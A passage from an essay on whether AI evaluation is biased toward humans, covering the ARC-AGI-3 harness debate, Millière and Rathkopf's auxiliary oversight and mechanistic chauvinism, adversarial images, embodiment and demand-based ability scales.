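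On the opposite reading, the adapter does part of what the test is supposed to measure. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* states this view in its title. Deciding what to remember is part of learning, and Astra was free to keep notes in the Standard harness, where a good learner should be able to write down what it will need later. ARC Prize says a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

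Comparing the Provider Adapter with harnesses that clearly contain part of the solution can help us judge between these readings. ARC Prize has released one that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying what human players did, and it would be useless on a new game. Researchers at Duke University built another with three public games in view. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one further game, but on another the model stayed at 0.0. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, is a general way of managing long conversations. It removed an obstacle without giving the model any information about how to play, and it worked on nearly all of the semi-private games.

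The adapter therefore gives the fairer comparison between a machine and people. The Standard harness remains useful for comparing models with each other and for measuring how well a model can organise its own notes. No harness can show what the model does alone, as Bennett argued about software in general.

A more serious doubt about the high scores is that a company could generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, which Chollet calls buying skill. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened, perhaps by accident, with the first two versions. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt didn't mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour, but the model still used ARC's number-to-colour code in its reasoning. ARC Prize designed the private games in ARC-AGI-3 to have little in common with the public ones, which makes such training less useful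 but doesn't rule it out.

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI. There is good reason for caution, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. The same caution would apply to a person whose only known achievement was winning these games.

### Two biases and an idealised human

Two years before OpenAI attributed this mistake to the official harness, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf described it in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024). They call it auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a model that fails a test must lack the ability the test is meant to measure. A nervous student may fail an exam on material she knows well, and a model may also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, asking a model whether "The keys is on the table" is grammatical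 also tests how well it answers questions about grammar. Checking whether the model gives a higher probability to "The keys are on the table" tests its grasp of the grammar more directly.

The other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a model's success because the model doesn't work as people do. Astra kept track of its games in a dense shorthand of coordinates and rules that no human tester would have written, but that is no reason to deny that it understood how the games worked.

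Asking about mechanisms isn't always chauvinism, though. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin points out that a big enough look-up table could produce all the right answers without being intelligent. He concludes that we can use what we know about how something works and where it came from as evidence without being biased. Legg and Hutter would count such a table as intelligent, but any table that someone could actually build would fail in situations it didn't cover, so even people who care only about success have a reason to ask how a system works. Gemini's knowledge of the colour code matters for the same reason, because it suggests that the model might do worse on puzzles unlike those it had seen. A critic who points to an unfamiliar mechanism should therefore be able to say where it would cause the system to fail.

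Both biases become worse when the examiner overestimates people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this anthropofabulation, which means judging other minds against an exaggerated picture of human performance. He introduced the word for animal research, where experimenters sometimes denied that an ape understood something because it might have relied on simple cues, without asking how often people rely on the same cues.

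*ARC-AGI-3* contains a possible example in its claim that the reasoning of current models is tied to what they know about a subject, whereas human reasoning is not. Experiments with a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason suggest otherwise. He showed people cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and asked which they would turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Few people correctly chose the vowel and the odd number. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a problem with the same logic, about who might be breaking a rule on the legal age for drinking beer, and about three quarters of them solved it. Human reasoning therefore does depend on familiar material, though perhaps less than a model's does.

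### Images that fool machines

Adversarial images show how these biases can affect the way people interpret an experiment. In the 2010s researchers found they could make an image-recognition network give absurd answers by changing a picture in ways people can't see. In the best-known case, a network recognises a photograph of a panda, then calls it a gibbon after someone adds a faint pattern of noise. Many people took this as proof that such networks never really recognised anything.

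In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested another explanation. They took a photograph of, say, a dog, altered it slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did this for a collection of photographs, choosing the new labels at random, so most of the labels looked wrong to a human. Then they trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The new network was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing among the ten categories.

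It could have learned this only from the faint patterns, which must therefore carry real information about cats and dogs. The original network had been using evidence that people can't see, and calling its successes fake for that reason would be mechanistic chauvinism. However, the patterns were useful for photographs from the same collection, and they might not help with photographs taken with a different camera or in fog. A driverless car that misreads an altered stop sign has also failed at its task, even if the pattern that misled it carries real information.

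Pictures altered to fool neural networks can also mislead people. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people such pictures for less than a tenth of a second, and the participants made more mistakes. People with time to look again can usually correct a first impression, whereas the networks in these experiments processed each picture only once.

### Is it anthropocentric to demand a body?

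In an early 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current AI systems already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Critics object that these systems have no bodies. Chen and his co-authors, quoted in Daily Nous, call this objection an anthropocentric bias "that seems to be wielded only against AI". They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent.

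In the comments, Will Conner replies that no serious expert requires a human body, and that many happily call molluscs intelligent. He thinks the real argument for a body is that general intelligence requires receiving feedback from an environment and adapting to it. That condition applies to any mind, so it isn't anthropocentric. But it doesn't obviously require a body, since a player of ARC-AGI-3 acts, sees what happens and changes its plans within a grid of coloured cells.

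Hawking is also a weaker example than he seems, because he grew up with a body that could walk, reach and handle things, and lost these abilities as an adult. Like the patients who could calculate after losing their grammar, he shows that a mind can keep an ability after losing something that may have helped the ability develop. The alien is a better example if it never had anything like a body, but we are only imagining that such a being could exist.

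Daniel Story raises a different objection to the commentary, which defines AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. If controlling a body is partly a cognitive task, then excluding it needs a justification, and it is odd to reject the requirement as "anthropocentric" when the definition itself uses humans as the standard. Chen and his co-authors could answer that "almost all" allows exceptions, but they would then have to explain why this exception is acceptable when others would not be.

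Whether a machine needs a body to be intelligent is a separate question from whether a general intelligence should be able to control one. Researchers can test that ability. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment from November 2026 in which nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot, while separate software kept it balanced. All nine earned full marks for moving through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None of them got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes.

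These are real failures at ordinary tasks, but the models may not be the only cause. In a separate experiment with physical robot arms, engineers improved the slow control software without changing the model, and the robot went from standing three bottles upright in five of ten attempts to doing so in all ten. The slow software had been an auxiliary factor of the kind that Millière and Rathkopf describe. In the simulation, every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf involved squeezing it between the robot's palms with the fingers open, though a person would probably have used their fingers.

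### Measuring what a task demands

If human scores are a poor unit for measuring other minds, examiners could measure the tasks instead. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They wrote 18 scales for how much a question requires of things like attention, logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. Each scale runs from zero, for no demand, to five or more. A language model then rated thousands of questions from existing tests on every scale.

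A system's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model answers nearly all questions that need level 2 reasoning, half of those at level 3 and hardly any at level 4. Its reasoning ability is about 3. If it then fails a question that needs level 2 reasoning and level 5 knowledge of chemistry, examiners can see that a lack of chemistry knowledge is the more likely cause. This directly remedies auxiliary oversight, which the Hendrycks battery doesn't do because it adds its ten scores together. Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 15 language models and used the results to predict which new questions each would get right. Their predictions were more accurate than those of several standard methods, especially for unfamiliar kinds of task.

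The levels come from written descriptions of what a question requires, not from the percentage of people who can answer it. A question therefore keeps its level whether schoolchildren, professors or machines take the test, and a machine can score higher than any human without reaching a ceiling. Both features make the scales less tied to humans than ARC-AGI-3's scoring.

People still wrote the descriptions and decided what separates one level from the next, and a language model trained on human writing applied them. The scales are therefore human-derived. They would also be human-specific if the order of difficulty they describe held only for people.

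How hard a task is depends partly on the mind that attempts it and on the form in which the task arrives, so no difficulty rating based on the task alone can be right for every mind. A person can see at a glance whether a green loop is closed, but a machine that receives the same picture as 900 numbers has to trace the line step by step. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers is laborious for a person but trivial for a calculator.

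Researchers can check how much this matters for a given system by testing whether it succeeds less often as the rated demand rises. The successful predictions suggest that language models follow the scales fairly well, as one would expect of systems that learned from human text. An octopus or a self-taught robot might fail at level 1 and succeed at level 4. That would mainly show that the scale's order of difficulty didn't fit the octopus or robot, and researchers would have to work out a different order from what it could actually do.
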